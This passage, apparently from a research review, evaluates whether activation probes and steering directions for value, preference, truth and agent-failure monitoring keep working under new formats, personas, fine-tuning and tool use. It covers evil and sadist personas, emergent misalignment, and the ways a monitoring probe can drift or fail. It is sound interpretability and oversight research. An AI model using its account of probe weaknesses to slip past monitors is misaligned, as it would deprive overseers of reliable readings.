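| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

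The probe determined the direction of every push, so the gains suggest that its rankings are useful. But Luo and colleagues compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs given random pushes of the same size. In Grid, they also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for some of the improvement. The gain for GPT-OSS-20B is only six maps out of 100, which would be statistically significant only if the model, when steered, still solved every map it had solved without steering.

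Qwen2.5-32B's reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 tasks that offered at least one choice between products. More than half of the evaluated decisions changed but the gain was modest, so many of the changes probably made little difference to the final purchase.

### How far the tests go beyond the training data

Luo and colleagues split their 1,400 Grid maps into 1,200 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. In WebShop, they used five train-test splits, none of which shared tasks between training and testing. The test cases were held out from training but came from the same environment and used the same prompt format as the training cases.

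The most demanding test involves detours, where a known obstacle makes the real path longer than the straight-line distance. The Grid probe still ranked the moves correctly there. Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the distance to the goal from every cell on the map, and it was much more accurate than the straight-line rule on cells that needed a detour. This is good evidence that the probes don't simply measure straight-line distance. But the training maps also contained obstacles and detours, so the result doesn't show that the probes work on a new kind of map.

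They report no tests on larger maps, on reworded prompts, or of transfer between Grid and WebShop. The probes can't be transferred directly, because the Grid probe gives four values at the end of a prompt and the WebShop probe compares two products.

Replacing product IDs would be an especially relevant test, because the WebShop probe reads activations at the ID itself, a string such as "b09lskqf8c". If a product got a new ID everywhere in the shop and the prompt, its value should stay almost the same, but every token at which the probe reads activations would change. The probe might still work, since the model has already processed the product's description by that point. Sun and Kazakov's swap was a gentler test in this respect, because their probe read the activation just after a call rather than at the ID.

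An action-value probe can also become outdated when the agent changes. The WebShop values assume that the model will continue without steering, so steering at every later choice changes the quantity that the probe should predict. Further training also changes it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe trained to predict a model's average reward on each prompt while reinforcement learning was changing the model. The probe's accuracy stayed stable, but they retrained it at every step. This shows that the values remained decodable, but doesn't show that a frozen probe would stay valid. The experiments covered single answers and left agent tasks with many turns to future work.

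### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value information in individual entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. Their target was the value of a state, the probability that the model will eventually answer a problem correctly. For a given policy,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

so a state's value is an average over the actions the model might take. A state-value probe can say that the model is likely to fail without showing which action would help. Xu and colleagues also used a small neural network with two layers rather than a linear probe, and they studied problems such as maths and coding rather than agents.

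The neurons that the probe weighted most heavily, less than 1% of the total, predicted the outcome about as well as all of them together. Before the model began its answer, the prediction was only moderately good, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.73 across four models and two benchmarks. At the end of the answer, on a different set of maths problems, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Doing this at layer 2 reduced the model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 75.2% to 37.0%, and doing it at layer 5 reduced it to 1.2%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The layer 2 edit left performance on factual questions roughly unchanged, so it didn't simply disable the model.

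These results show that some of the neurons are important for reasoning, but not that this is because they carry value. Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons they selected may overlap with entries with unusually large activations, and that training the probe on different answers may select different neurons. Zeroing four other kinds of unusually influential component did less damage at layer 2, which weakens the concern about overlap but doesn't rule it out.

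They also took a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH500 and tested it, without retraining, on GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems. It got an AUROC of 0.692, close to the 0.69 they report for the same model on MATH500, so changing datasets seems to have made little difference. But question length alone gave an AUROC of 0.661 on GSM8K, and both datasets consist of maths problems. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a value probe would still work on a different kind of task, or whether an action-value probe would still work after any change of dataset or task.

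### Robust behaviour and a robust probe

Arghal and colleagues made much larger changes to the input, but tested only their effect on behaviour. They gave 300 fully visible maps to GPT-OSS-20B as grids of symbols, ranging from 7×7 to 15×15. They reflected each map, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start and the goal, or exchanged its rows and columns. These changes can alter much of the text but preserve the map's size, its obstacle density and the length of the best path.

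None of the four changes significantly affected how often the agent reached the goal or chose an optimal move. With 300 pairs, a paired t-test would have 80% power to detect an effect size (d) of about 0.16, so a large average effect is unlikely. The agent could still have solved different maps before and after each change.

A frozen probe may fail after a rotation even if the agent does equally well, because the model may now carry the same information in a different direction. A probe can also be accurate when the agent chooses poorly, as Luo and colleagues found.

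The transformations would make a good test for a probe, provided that its target changes in the right way. A probe of the distance to the goal should give the same reading after each of the four transformations, but an action-value probe's readings should change with the directions of the moves. If the map turns 90 degrees clockwise, a good move to the right becomes a good move down, so the probe's readings for the four moves should change places.

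Arghal and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the distance to the goal, but its average error was more than three steps, and they didn't apply it to transformed maps. They also tried to decode the contents of each cell. On 11×11 maps, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of cells and a small neural network for 75.7%, which they took to suggest that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

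The design of the linear probe gives a simpler explanation. Its inputs were the activation and the coordinates of the cell in question, so its score for the label "goal" has the form

w · h + a x + b y + c

The activation h adds the same amount to every cell's score on a map, so whatever h contains, the probe ranks the cells in the same order on every map and can't find a goal that moves. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate outputs for each cell, and their linear probe identified 96.3% of cells correctly in the same model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues used smaller maps and listed the cells differently in their prompts, but the lower figure is poor evidence against a linear probe.

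Arghal and colleagues also found an irrelevant change that did affect behaviour. They added a key to maps with no door, so collecting it served no purpose. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Since the key doesn't change the distance to the goal, an accurate action-value probe should rank the moves as before, even when the agent turns towards the key.

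## Probes of what a model prefers, under new instructions, personas and questions

A preference probe, unlike an action-value probe, is meant to measure the model's own inclination. If an instruction makes the model favour a task it used to avoid, the probe's reading must therefore rise rather than stay constant.

An experimenter who changes the context, such as the instructions or a character description, has to measure the model's choices again before judging the probe. Gilg and colleagues did this for two chat models, using instructions that praise or condemn a topic and characters whose tastes differ from the usual assistant's.

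### From choices to a preference score

They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which cover real user requests, everyday instructions, competition maths, harmful requests and requests that set values against each other. The model chose one task from each pair, shown in random order, and completed it. They fitted each task's utility μ to these choices with the formula

P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

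Under Hai and Li's formula, which uses Φ, the model chooses a task over one whose utility is 1 lower about 84% of the time. The utilities seem reliable, since three repeat measurements correlated with the original utilities at 0.94. This figure appears only in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier forum post on the project.

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It reads the residual stream while the model processes a single task, before the model has written anything. In Gemma-3-27B it reads the token that closes the user's message, and in Qwen-3.5-122B the last token of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained it on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to choose the penalty, and tested it on the rest with utilities from a separate round of choices. They also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested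 on the one left out. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks on a topic absent from training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The probe therefore loses little accuracy on new topics, but the direction it learns depends on the mix of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues removed the everyday instructions and refitted everything on Gemma, the remaining tasks kept nearly the same utilities (a correlation of 0.931), while the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.705, where 1 means the same direction.

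### Task features or evaluation

Gilg and colleagues consider two explanations for this accuracy. The probe may detect descriptive features of the task. Gemma prefers maths tasks and avoids harmful requests, so a probe that recognised only those two kinds of task would predict many of its choices. Or the probe may detect the model's own evaluation of the task.

Much of the signal is in the text itself. Probes at layer 2 of Gemma, where the model has barely begun to process the task, already reach a correlation of about 0.6. To test how well text alone predicts the utilities, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns passages into vectors for search. It predicted the utilities less well than the original probe, and the gap was larger on unseen topics. In a starker comparison, which again appears only in the forum post, a smaller encoder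 reached 0.35 on unseen topics, while the probe on Gemma reached 0.82.

With ordinary tasks, though, a task's content and the model's preference for it always change together. Gilg and colleagues separated them by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the instructions. They used instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", then compared the change in the probe's reading for each task with the change in how often the model chose it. For tasks on the topic, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a harder version, the prompt was negative about cheese and the task was a maths problem about cheese, so that two preferences conflicted. The correlation was still 0.86.

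Another experiment used ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, such as one expressing a fascination with TED talks on AI or a distaste for them. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50.

These results rule out a probe that reads only the task, but not one that reads descriptive features of the whole prompt, such as whether the task mentions something the prompt praised. Such a probe would respond to "You adore cheese" even if the model made no evaluation. It might also handle the maths problem about cheese, by adding a bonus or penalty for cheese to its usual score for maths.

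A high correlation also doesn't show that the readings moved far enough. The forum post reports a test that comes closer to showing this, in which new utilities were fitted under the prompts about single topics. The new utilities barely correlated with the default ones (0.11), but the original probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.63. Both figures come only from the post. The probe's predictions had changed along with the utilities, but they were less accurate than under the default prompt.

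### The evil persona

Gilg and colleagues' strongest evidence for evaluation comes from a character called Damien Kross, whose prompt describes cruelty as his only aim. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote a compliant reply to each on the model's behalf. They then read the probe at the end of the reply and subtracted the harmless reading from the harmful one:

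| Probe | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder's output | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference probe's gap changed sign but the encoder's didn't, although both were based on the same text. One would expect this if Gemma represented the harmful replies as good while playing a character who likes them.

The gap changed sign only in Gemma, and only at the end of a finished reply. It shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. The baseline encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference probe did at the end of the user's message. The encoder's scores for true and false statements also swapped when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so text alone can produce a flip.

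### Steering

Pushing the activations along the direction changes which task Gemma chooses, which would not be expected if the direction only described tasks. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from those for the other's. As they varied the push from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on where the range ends. In the forum post, steering had shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma had no firm favourite. The layer may explain the difference, since steering in the paper worked best at layers 17 to 26 and the post's probe came from layer 31.

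Steering barely worked on Qwen, even though its probe was more accurate than Gemma's. The swing was 0.06 in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Erasing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of choices the same. The direction can therefore control Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them. Other directions also carry preference information, though probes that relied on them failed on new topics.

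The evidence that the probe tracks the model's evaluations is fairly good in Gemma, where the persona test and the steering results support it. In Qwen, the evidence is mainly correlations under changed instructions, which could also arise if the probe tracked only how the model interprets the prompt.

### How far the reading follows a persona

Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for six personas on Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and applied the probe they had trained without any persona. For every persona, the probe predicted the persona's utilities better than the default assistant's utilities did. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of +0.243 with the probe's readings and −0.146 with the default assistant's utilities.

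They treat the correlation between the two sets of utilities as a limit on what a probe could achieve if it only predicted the assistant's tastes. It isn't strictly a limit, because the probe predicts those tastes imperfectly and its errors might happen to match the evil persona's tastes. If its readings correlated at 0.867 with the assistant's utilities and didn't change with the persona, they could still correlate with the evil persona's utilities at up to 0.37. But to reach 0.243, the probe's errors would have to correlate at about 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that the assistant's don't explain. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the readings almost certainly changed with the persona. This could be confirmed by taking readings without the persona prompt, which should predict the evil persona's choices less well.

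However, the sign of the result may be fragile. The forum post tested a sadist persona with the same name and got −0.16, close to what a copy of the assistant's preferences would have scored in the paper. The two experiments used different sets of tasks and probed different tokens.

The probes' readings also shifted too little when the persona changed. Gilg and colleagues applied probes trained on one persona to another, in 30 combinations that excluded the default assistant. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona the model was playing, and at 0.674 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. A developer who used such a probe after a change of persona would mostly see the old persona's preferences. Training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation across personas from 0.49 to 0.71, with 2,000 training tasks in each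 case.

The direction controlled choices under all six personas. Pushing it one way or the other changed the probability of a choice by 0.90 on average. Gilg and colleagues could use it to make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which is evidence against the direction merely encoding obedience to the persona prompt.

The same persona also shows how hard it is to say what a model prefers. When choosing between tasks, Gemma's evil persona showed preferences opposed to the assistant's. But when researchers gave it harmful requests one at a time, without steering, it complied with none of them.

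### A changed model or a broken probe

Personas can also come from training. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist and measured its new utilities. The original probe's readings correlated with these utilities at −0.10, while a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.71. The preferences were still linearly readable, but the original probe's direction no longer captured them. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights.

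Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compare old and new probes more systematically. They study truth rather than preference. Their question is whether a model that plays Darwin in 1882, and accordingly asserts that light travels through an aether, comes to represent the claim as true. They trained a logistic probe on true and false statements, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 30 personas, and refitted the probe on each fine-tuned model. They then scored 14,400 statements with each combination of model and probe. These are the average scores over all personas:

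| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.35 when measured with the original probe and by 0.29 with the refitted one. The two results would have differed more if fine-tuning had made the original probe invalid. The 0.06 difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but at most a fifth of the average effect of changing the model or the probe. The two probes' directions were also nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.97.

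As the top row of the table shows, refitting the probe lowered the score by 0.43 on the original model, whose beliefs could not have changed. A developer who refitted a probe after an update and saw a lower average might therefore blame the update for a shift caused by the new probe.

The probes in the two-by-two test were trained on plain text, and the test used layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text can't separate true statements from false ones at layers 24 to 30 of this model once the statements appear in chat format. If the test's statements were in chat format, as in the rest of the study, the table shows that two probes agree with each other, but not that either still tracked truth.

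Other kinds of training rotated the truth direction much further. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. After this training, the cosine between the original and refitted truth directions fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 in three models. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured how much the probe scores of denials of historical atrocities rose, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. In Qwen 3 8B, the scores rose by 0.16 with the refitted probe and by 0.52, about three times as much, with the original probe.

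A probe's direction can also remain useful after its scale has become outdated. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama more deeply on each character's outlook using Open Character Training. They measured how much more the probe's scores rose for the character's false beliefs than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The difference was 0.20 with the refitted probe and 0.04 with the original. When they kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the new model's scores, the difference was 0.39. The original probe had barely registered the change because its scale was outdated, which a developer can correct without retraining the probe.

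The same design needs an extra step for preferences. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the model, so the same labels work for both models. Preference labels come from the model's own choices, which fine-tuning may change, so an experimenter would have to compare the probe's readings with both the old and the new utilities. For the sadist, a strong correlation between the original probe's readings and the assistant's utilities would show that the probe still tracked the old preferences. Correlations near zero with both sets of utilities would mean that it no longer tracked preferences at all.

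### Truth under role-play

A truth probe's scores should stay the same when a model plays a character, because the facts don't change. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe mostly met this standard. Fine-tuning Llama on in-character answers moved the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true. The model's behaviour was consistent with this, as it gave up most of the false claims when challenged and defended only 14% of them.

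Gilg and colleagues' preference probe behaved differently on similar material. By default, it scores true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, so on ordinary inputs it could be mistaken for a truth probe. When they told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different ways of creating a persona, but it shows that two probes can agree on ordinary inputs and disagree when the context changes.

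Behaviour is also an imperfect check. After Open Character Training, Llama defended 62% of its character's false beliefs, slightly more than the 56% of false claims that the misaligned model defended. Yet its truth readings had moved less than half as far as the misaligned model's.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A conversation can change a probe's reading without any training. The clearest case is Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe, which flipped after they announced an "opposite day". Gilg and colleagues take that work to show that such features reorganise during a conversation to fit the role the model is playing, and they see their own results as extending this to preferences.

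This could happen in two ways. The activations may move along a direction that keeps its meaning, in which case the probe still works and the model's evaluation has changed. Or the direction that represents the property may rotate, so the probe measures something else. The score w · h(x) can change by the same amount in either case. To tell them apart, an experimenter could refit the probe on late turns of a conversation and reuse the two-by-two design, with early and late turns in place of the original and fine-tuned models.

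Sturgeon and colleagues come close to this with prompts that contain up to 32 questions and answers about a character's life, but not the character's name. After ten question-answer pairs, the truth probe's scores at layer 30 of Llama fell by 3.44 for plainly true statements and by 2.33 for absurdly false ones. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore have classified far more statements as false. The probe fails at layer 30 in chat format anyway, which may partly explain the drops.

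Even irrelevant text affected the comparison between claims the character would have believed and claims he would have rejected. In Qwen 3 8B, his own biography raised the scores of the believed claims by 1.18 relative to the rejected ones. Encyclopaedia-style facts written by GPT and unrelated to him lowered the same difference by 2.24, while facts copied from Wikipedia hardly changed it. An invariance test that used only the Wikipedia passages would have missed this effect.

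For the preference direction, the only evidence about conversations is one short steering test. Gilg and colleagues moved the evil persona's description to an earlier turn, had the model reply "Understood.", and then offered the two tasks. Steering still moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 0.10 to 0.90, nearly the same as when the description and the tasks were in one message. This two-turn test is mild and doesn't show whether readings stay accurate after fifty turns.

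### Ratings, choices and free answers

So far "preference" has mostly meant a choice between two tasks. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, ask whether other ways of questioning a model reveal the same preferences. They presented 5,144 situations from four question banks to 35 model configurations, through three main interfaces:

| Interface | What the model does | What the probe predicts | Transfer to another bank, relative to shuffled labels |
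|---|---|---|---|
| L1, rating | Rates one proposed response on a six-step scale | The rating | +0.773 (rank correlation) |
| L2, choice | Picks between two responses, shown in both orders | The choice | −0.121 (balanced accuracy) |
| L3, free answer | Writes its own response | Scores for ten values, such as security, that another model finds in the answer | +0.263 (rank correlation) |

The banks cover long social situations, dilemmas about AI, everyday dilemmas and short moral choices. Chetvergov and colleagues trained each probe on one bank and tested it on another. The last column shows the median score after subtracting the score a probe gets when the labels are shuffled among situations.

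The choice probe did worse than its shuffled baseline, although the models' choices were consistent. Chetvergov and colleagues checked whether models chose the response they had earlier rated higher. In all 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the models did so more often than chance in every bank, and 10 of the 17 also passed stricter checks on coverage and significance. If the models' ratings and choices agree in every bank, a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that their preferences are unstable.

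Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that models represent conflicts in a way specific to each bank, but the score below the baseline could arise because the labels mean different things in different banks. Shuffled labels should give a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, which would put the transferred probe at about 0.38, so its predictions tended to be backwards. This could happen if the probe learns to predict whether the model picks the first or second response listed, and one bank tends to list the cautious response first while another tends to list the bold one first. A probe that correctly detects caution would then fail on transfer.

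The rating probe's success may be equally misleading. Its transfer score comes from activations recorded after the model has answered, and the answer is one of the same six phrases in every bank. A probe that detected only the phrase would transfer almost perfectly, even if it detected no preference. The ratings could also be predicted before the model answered, but that result comes from tests within a bank. The scores for ratings and choices aren't on the same scale, because a correlation can exceed its baseline by up to 1 and balanced accuracy by only up to 0.5.

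Ratings, direct choices and free answers can give different results about what a model favours. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight direct comparisons, and wrote its own answer about legal options, safety and regaining control. Across configurations, the ranking of the ten values correlated at a median of 0.73 between ratings and choices but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers, though the second figure depends partly on the model that scores the text. A probe trained on one of these measures may therefore look inaccurate on another even if it still predicts the measure it was trained on.

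### Preferences that depend on the job

Preferences can also shift when the model isn't asked to play a character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of countries, for example on which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. They posed each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

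Comparing every pair of these contexts for each model and trait gave 300 comparisons. The models' choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), when chance alone would produce about 15. On matters of taste, all five models leaned more towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and more towards the Global North when given the bare question. The bare question, which is the usual setting for measuring preferences, therefore gave results near one end of each model's range.

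Trhlik and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models compared how good 50 outcomes would be. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

These results are about choices rather than activations, but they change what to expect of a preference probe. Suppose a developer trains a probe on bare questions and then uses it while the model writes video scripts. If the readings stay the same, they probably misrepresent what the model would choose in that context. If they change, the developer would need to measure choices there too, to tell whether the probe has failed or followed a real shift.

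### No test in tool-using agents

None of these experiments involved an agent with tools. Gilg and colleagues' models read and did tasks, Sturgeon and colleagues' models judged statements, and the other two studies used questionnaires and writing tasks. In the closest evidence from tool use, Dabas and colleagues found that memories of a user's habits move an agent's activations along directions for traits such as impatience. But they learned those directions from instructions rather than from choices between tasks.

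In the shop episode, a preference probe would have to measure how the model regards the job of recolouring the lamp when its context already holds several tool calls, order records and the customer's complaints. Any of that text might change the preference itself, as a biography or a deployment context does, or might change the probe's reading while the preference stays the same. Steering that works in chat also may not work on tool calls. To check the readings, researchers would have to interrupt the agent at different points, offer it a different job and see which job it picks.

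## Probes when the input format, task or setting changes

Some linear probes predict an agent's mistakes rather than data values, action values or preferences. Like value probes, they are weighted sums of activations, so if a harmless change of format breaks one, it could break a value probe too. If a mistake probe keeps working after the change, that is weaker evidence that a value probe would, because a model may represent "about to fail" more consistently than it represents how good an action is.

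### A numbered list in place of JSON

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that sometimes acts on page elements that don't exist. At each step, the agent (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) received a description of a live web page and a list of allowed actions in JSON, and had to copy one action from the list. On a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Such actions, which Aghzal and colleagues call hallucinated, made up 32.6% of 2,071 actions over 300 tasks.

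They trained probes to predict these errors at each of the model's 28 layers and at three points in the text. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out episodes. Probes did better at the point where the agent begins to write the selector, the code that identifies a page element. By then the agent has already written a one-sentence thought and the type of action, so a probe may be using simple clues in that text.

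The later probe was also much better for steering. Aghzal and colleagues pushed the activations along its direction, towards "valid", and at the best strength 85.4% of hallucinated actions became valid while 7.0% of valid actions became hallucinated. The best result with the end-of-prompt probe was 41.5% and 10.8%. An action counts as valid if it appears in the list, so these figures don't show that the agent chose a useful action.

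Aghzal and colleagues then ran the agent on the same tasks with the actions in a numbered list, and told it to answer in that style too. The original probes became much less accurate, although the paper shows this only as a chart, without exact AUROCs. The same steering direction also fixed fewer errors:

| Strength of the push | Errors fixed, JSON | Valid actions broken, JSON | Errors fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
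|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The percentages in the bottom row are consistent with 35 of 41 errors fixed with JSON and 18 of 31 with the numbered list. Because there are so few cases, the 95% interval for the 27-point drop is wide, from about 7 to 48 points.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is entangled with the format of the actions. That is likely, but the new format also changed the order in which the agent writes the parts of an action. The selector comes before the element's visible text in the JSON format and after it in the numbered list. An agent that has already written "Search" is close to making the error by the time it reaches the selector, so a push at that point may come too late.

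The two sets of runs probably also visited different pages. In another experiment, Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list and let the agent continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same element only 28.1% of the time. They don't report a probe trained afresh on the numbered lists, which would have shown whether the model still carried the information in a different direction.

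### How a direction becomes tied to a format

Many probes standardise each entry of the activation before weighting it, and the steering formula in the web study implies that its probes did so. The score is then

s = Σⱼ wⱼ (hⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ + b

where mⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of entry j in the training data. Suppose an entry mostly reflects the format of the text. Across JSON prompts it hardly varies, so σⱼ might be 0.01. If a numbered list moves the entry by 0.05, its standardised value moves by 5, further than it ever did in training. The penalty on large weights limits the damage from any one entry, but an activation has thousands of entries and the small shifts can add up.

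Such a shift affects every numbered-list prompt about equally, so it raises or lowers all the scores together. The ranking gets worse when the probe relies on a clue that works in only one format. Suppose the agent makes most of its errors when it types rather than clicks, and the probe detects typing from an activation pattern that follows the JSON text for that action. This clue improves the probe's accuracy on ordinary JSON prompts. In the numbered list, the pattern may be missing or occur for other reasons, and the probe then ranks some valid actions above hallucinated ones.

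The two lists contain the same actions, but the new format replaces the brackets, quotation marks and field names around each action and changes the tokens just before the point where the probe reads. Because the model computes its activations from every token, these changes can affect what the probe reads. Typing errors can too, and David and colleagues found that recalibration alone could not correct the problem.

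### Goal-drift probes

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports much better results after a different kind of change. The agent was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and used the ReAct style, which alternates written reasoning with actions. A linear probe predicted three steps in advance whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989.

Step number could explain part of that accuracy. An agent can fail by running out of steps, so a late step is itself a warning sign. To control for this, the researchers removed step number from the activations. In a standard version of this control, one fits each entry of the activation as

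hⱼ = aⱼ + cⱼ t + eⱼ

where t is the step number, and keeps only the remainder eⱼ. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so step number doesn't account for most of the probe's success. The control removes only straight-line trends, though. If an entry stays flat for 20 steps and then jumps, some information about the step survives in the remainder.

The probe also did well on tasks and runs that were absent from its training data:

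| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Task types held out from training | 0.99 on average |
| Two new collections of runs with different random seeds | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| A separate set of ALFWorld tasks (about 970 runs) | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| A second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.97 to 0.98 |

Surprisingly, the probe ranked about 10% of pairs wrongly with new random seeds, compared with 1% with new task types. Runs from the same collection may share details that help the probe, and those details remain when a task type is held out. If so, the test with new seeds is the better guide to how the probe would perform in use.

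Llama's activations have a different number of entries from Qwen's, so the same probe weights can't be applied to both. The high score on Llama therefore shows that the method works on a second model, not that a frozen probe transfers between models.

Some of these scores may also reflect how hard the tasks were. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90:

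- Of the 100 pairs of a failed run and a successful one, 81 match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy task, and the predictor ranks them correctly.
- Another 18 pairs come from within a single task. They are ties and count as half.
- The last pair matches the one failure on the easy task with the one success on the hard task, and the predictor ranks it wrongly.

Within either task, the same predictor scores 0.5. On a large set of coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 without using anything from the run it was scoring. But early monitors typically scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, and linear probes of activations were also weak at that stage.

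The goal-drift probe's score may also partly reflect task difficulty, since another probe on the same agent identified the task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Testing on held-out task types partly addresses this, because the probe can't have learned the failure rate of a type absent from its training data. But tasks of the same type can also differ in difficulty, and a probe may detect general signs of a hard task. Comparing repeated attempts at the same ALFWorld task would show how much of the 0.989 score comes from the run itself rather than the task.

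Probes for different kinds of failure had similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79. *Goal-Drift Probes* interprets this as a sign of a single "about-to-fail" axis, but an axis that tracked task difficulty could produce the same result.

### Variety in training and distance from it

The web probe and the goal-drift probe used the same model, so the difference in their performance probably comes from the kinds of change they were tested on. The web agent's training data covered many sites and tasks but only one way of listing actions, so the numbered list changed something that had been constant throughout training. *Goal-Drift Probes* held out one kind of household task and kept other kinds in training. The training activations therefore already varied between kinds of task, and a direction that worked for only one kind would have fit the training data poorly.

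More training data from the same format wouldn't have helped the web probe much. Training on both formats would have made it less likely to rely on a clue that works only in JSON, much as varied personas helped a preference probe transfer. It might still have failed on a third format.

The tests also differed in how far they departed from training. Every goal-drift test stayed inside ALFWorld, whereas the web study's numbered list changed the prompt, the agent's own output and the text next to where the probe was read. The goal-drift probe might have done just as badly if ALFWorld had presented its observations in a new layout. Its results are good evidence that a failure probe can still work on new tasks in a familiar setting, but they provide little evidence about new formats, and the web study tested only one format change.

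### From chat to tool use

Moving a model from chat into an agent changes the format, the length of the context and the kind of text around each request, all at once. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how this affects steering, which uses directions much like those of linear probes. The experiment had three steps:

1. In chat, compare activations when the model shows a trait and when it suppresses it, and take the difference as a direction.
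2. Add this direction to the activations at a range of strengths, both in single-turn chat and in a ReAct agent with dummy tools.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the effect in each setting and find its midpoint, the strength that produces half the effect.

These are the midpoints from the experiments that pushed models towards the trait:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Agent as a share of chat |
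|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |

The units differ between models, so only the last column is comparable across rows. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B needed a much smaller push as agents than in chat, Qwen2.5-3B needed about the same, and Llama needed a larger one. The Llama result is less secure because its interval included zero when Pinto dropped the highest strengths under a stricter rule.

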